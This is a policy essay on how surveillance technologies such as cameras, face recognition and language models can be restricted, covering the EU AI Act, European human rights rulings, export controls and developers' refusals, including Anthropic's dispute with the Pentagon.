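| Technology | Visible infrastructure? | Low demand? | One point of enforcement? | Where a limit could hold |
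|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | Yes | No | Often, but it is the buyer | Permits, and rules on deleting footage |
| Face-recognition software | No | No | No, many companies sell it | Police budgets and access to photo databases |
| Training a language model | Yes, large data centres | No | Partly, there are few chip makers | Chip sales |
| Using a language model | Hardly | No | Only if its developer hosts it | The developer's accounts |

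All of these technologies are in demand. Sandberg says the ban on human reproductive cloning succeeded simply because hardly anyone wanted cloning, but cameras appeal to shopkeepers, drivers and parents as well as to police.

Cameras are the easiest surveillance technology to see and often have a single buyer, which should make a ban easier to enforce. But a ban holds when the people who decide on it are separate from the people who want to use the technology. A city council can overrule its police, for example, while in a one-party state the same people decide both whether to ban cameras and whether to use them.

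Police can get around even a city council's ban. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its own agencies, including the police, to use face recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's officers had asked other police forces to run searches for them. The city could enforce the ban on its own software, but had no way to enforce it on software belonging to neighbouring forces.

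Sandberg's cases suggest some less obvious places to intervene. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without outlawing online gambling. People could still get around the rule, but a large American market never developed. A legislature could similarly refuse public money for live face recognition, since it is much easier to check spending than to check whether the software is on a police computer.

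He also finds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself, because companies and scientists avoid legal trouble. Since police contracts in China helped firms develop new software, closing part of the market could delay later versions, even if all existing copies stayed in use.

Restrictions are also hard to time, because people seldom know a technology's effects while it is still easy to influence. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. Face recognition is well past that early stage. Police use of language models was still fairly new in China at the end of 2025, so limits on using AI to read everybody's messages probably have a better chance of working than limits on cameras, at least in countries that don't yet use AI this way.

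### The law on face recognition

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal limits. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, mainly live face recognition used to scan crowds. It also prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or camera footage.

The ban on live scanning has three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes listed in the law. A national law has to permit the use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve it beforehand, although in urgent cases police can start scanning and request approval within 24 hours.

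These are real constraints, but they leave out much of what matters to a protester. The prohibition covers only live scanning, so police who record a demonstration and search the footage a week later fall under looser rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that treats a protest movement as a security threat has an obvious reason to use this exemption, and any challenge would then go through national courts and human rights law. The Act doesn't stop a European company from exporting a system that police couldn't lawfully use at home.

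Human rights law can also limit police face recognition, as the European Court of Human Rights showed in *Glukhin v. Russia* in July 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this online, and apparently used face recognition to identify him and then the metro's live system to catch him a few days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. The European court unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It required detailed rules and strong safeguards for police face recognition, without ruling it out altogether, and saw no pressing need to use it against a peaceful protester.

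The ruling came too late to restrain Russia. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that Russia had left the court's jurisdiction in September 2022, and that the judges could hear the case only because Glukhin had complained before then. The precedent is still valid for the countries that remain. It is therefore most useful in countries with fairly good courts and an uncertain future, where judges can set limits before a worse government inherits the cameras.

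### Who sells surveillance AI and who buys it

Most governments that want face recognition can buy it. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues assembled a database of international AI deals, including 201 face-recognition deals by Chinese exporters and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The researchers found no such pattern in purchases of American AI or of other advanced technologies from China.

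Purchases of surveillance AI also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, since a ruler who is dismantling the courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan. Counting deals also gives a pilot project the same weight as a national system. But the link with unrest matches the same researchers' findings inside China. It suggests that a licensing authority should look hardest at orders from governments facing demonstrations, because those are the most likely to be meant for control.

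Existing export controls are poorly suited to this trade. In 2019 the United States restricted American sales to several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and SenseTime, because of their role in Xinjiang. The restrictions make it harder for these companies to buy American parts, but don't forbid them to sell cameras to other countries. Since 2021, European exporters have needed permission to sell certain surveillance tools if they know the tools are likely to be used for repression. The rule covers equipment designed for covert surveillance, which describes spyware better than visible street cameras.

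Export controls act at an earlier stage, by limiting access to chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has repeatedly changed which chips the rules cover. Such controls can slow the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones. Suppose a million people send 40 million messages a day and a government wants a model to read them all. At 300 tokens (fragments of words) per message, including instructions, the model must process 12 billion tokens a day. If one chip processes 10,000 tokens a second, it can handle 864 million a day, so 14 chips are enough. For 100 million people the government would need about 1,400 chips, far fewer than companies use to train a leading model.

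Another reason Buterin dislikes export controls is that they assume "we trust our side, but not the other side". He would rather limit everyone equally. His objection has some merit when applied to surveillance, because a country that denies chips to a rival can still monitor its own citizens.

China has proposed its own export controls in a draft published on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until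 the final list takes effect.

No other government could, in principle, do more than China's to slow the trade in surveillance AI, but the draft would help only if Chinese officials refused licences to foreign police forces, which are some of Chinese companies' best customers. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so a foreign security service could keep using a Chinese model over the internet or download an open one.

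### When developers refuse

Developers can restrict harmful uses faster than legislatures can. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid scoring people by their behaviour or personal traits and using real-time biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement. The company has also closed the accounts of users, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, who asked for help with surveillance proposals. Anthropic has gone further by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

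Closing an account affects only one user of one product, and that user can open another account under a different name or go to a competitor. A company can also enforce its rule only where it can see what its customers are doing. This puts enforcement in conflict with privacy, because a developer that inspects every request to catch police misuse also reads a great many private conversations.

Earlier refusals had mixed results, since one supplier's refusal delays a determined customer for about as long as it takes to switch to another. In 2020 IBM left the general face-recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, but other companies went on supplying it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud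 to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The hardest test so far has involved a democratic government. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the US Defense Department under contracts that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

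Amodei argues that restricting surveillance to "lawful" uses doesn't limit it much. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, for the whole population. He thinks this is legal only because the law hasn't adapted to AI. He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and he objects to autonomous weapons mainly because he thinks today's models aren't reliable enough.

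The Pentagon denied this. DW quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the military "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might be about definitions. This seems likely, because it is otherwise hard to see why the two sides couldn't agree, and an official could regard analysing purchased data as lawful and not as surveillance. Anthropic told Fortune that the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained legal language that would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will".

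The Pentagon's other reasons concerned control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior defence official, pointed out that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights. Michael also doubted that the software would keep working when needed, because an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "kill switch". It has also said that operational decisions belong to the military and that it seeks no part in them.

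An army needs to know that its tools won't stop in the middle of an operation, and it is reasonable for elected governments, not companies, to decide how to fight. But these arguments apply much better to weapons than to domestic surveillance. A model's refusal to compile files on millions of Americans doesn't put a soldier in danger. If the practice is already illegal, the Pentagon loses very little by signing a contract that excludes it.

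In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The courts have so far disagreed about whether he could:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". Her order still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out.
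- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that restrictions on a model could make military operations fail, and held that the law didn't require a bad motive. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and not because of its views.

Neither ruling gives developers a secure right to refuse. According to Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech. Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s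 Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the first sanctions, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which is a fair guide to how much delay one company's refusal can cause when a rival is willing to supply the Pentagon. The refusal may matter more for starting a public debate about the purchase of Americans' data, because Congress could close that legal gap for every supplier at once.

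### Models that nobody can withdraw

A developer's refusal works only while the customer needs something from the developer, and a police force that has downloaded an open-weight model no longer needs anything. The developer can ban surveillance in the licence, but it is unlikely to discover a breach and even less likely to win a lawsuit against a foreign ministry.

Training the model to decline surveillance requests doesn't help much either, because anyone with the parameters can train it further until it complies. Buterin calls this step a "speed-bump". Open models follow the best closed ones so closely that even if every closed developer refused, it would delay a capable police force only by months.

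There is a case for developers to think hard before releasing the parameters of a model that is unusually good at tracking or profiling people. The case against open models in general is weaker, because activists and hospitals use them too, and someone who runs a model on her own laptop doesn't have to send her questions to a company that a government could force to hand them over.

To turn a model into a monitoring system, somebody still has to connect it to cameras and police records, keep it running, and adapt it to languages such as Uyghur that commercial models handle badly. Engineers and companies can refuse to do this work, and export authorities can require a licence for it, long after the model has become free to download.
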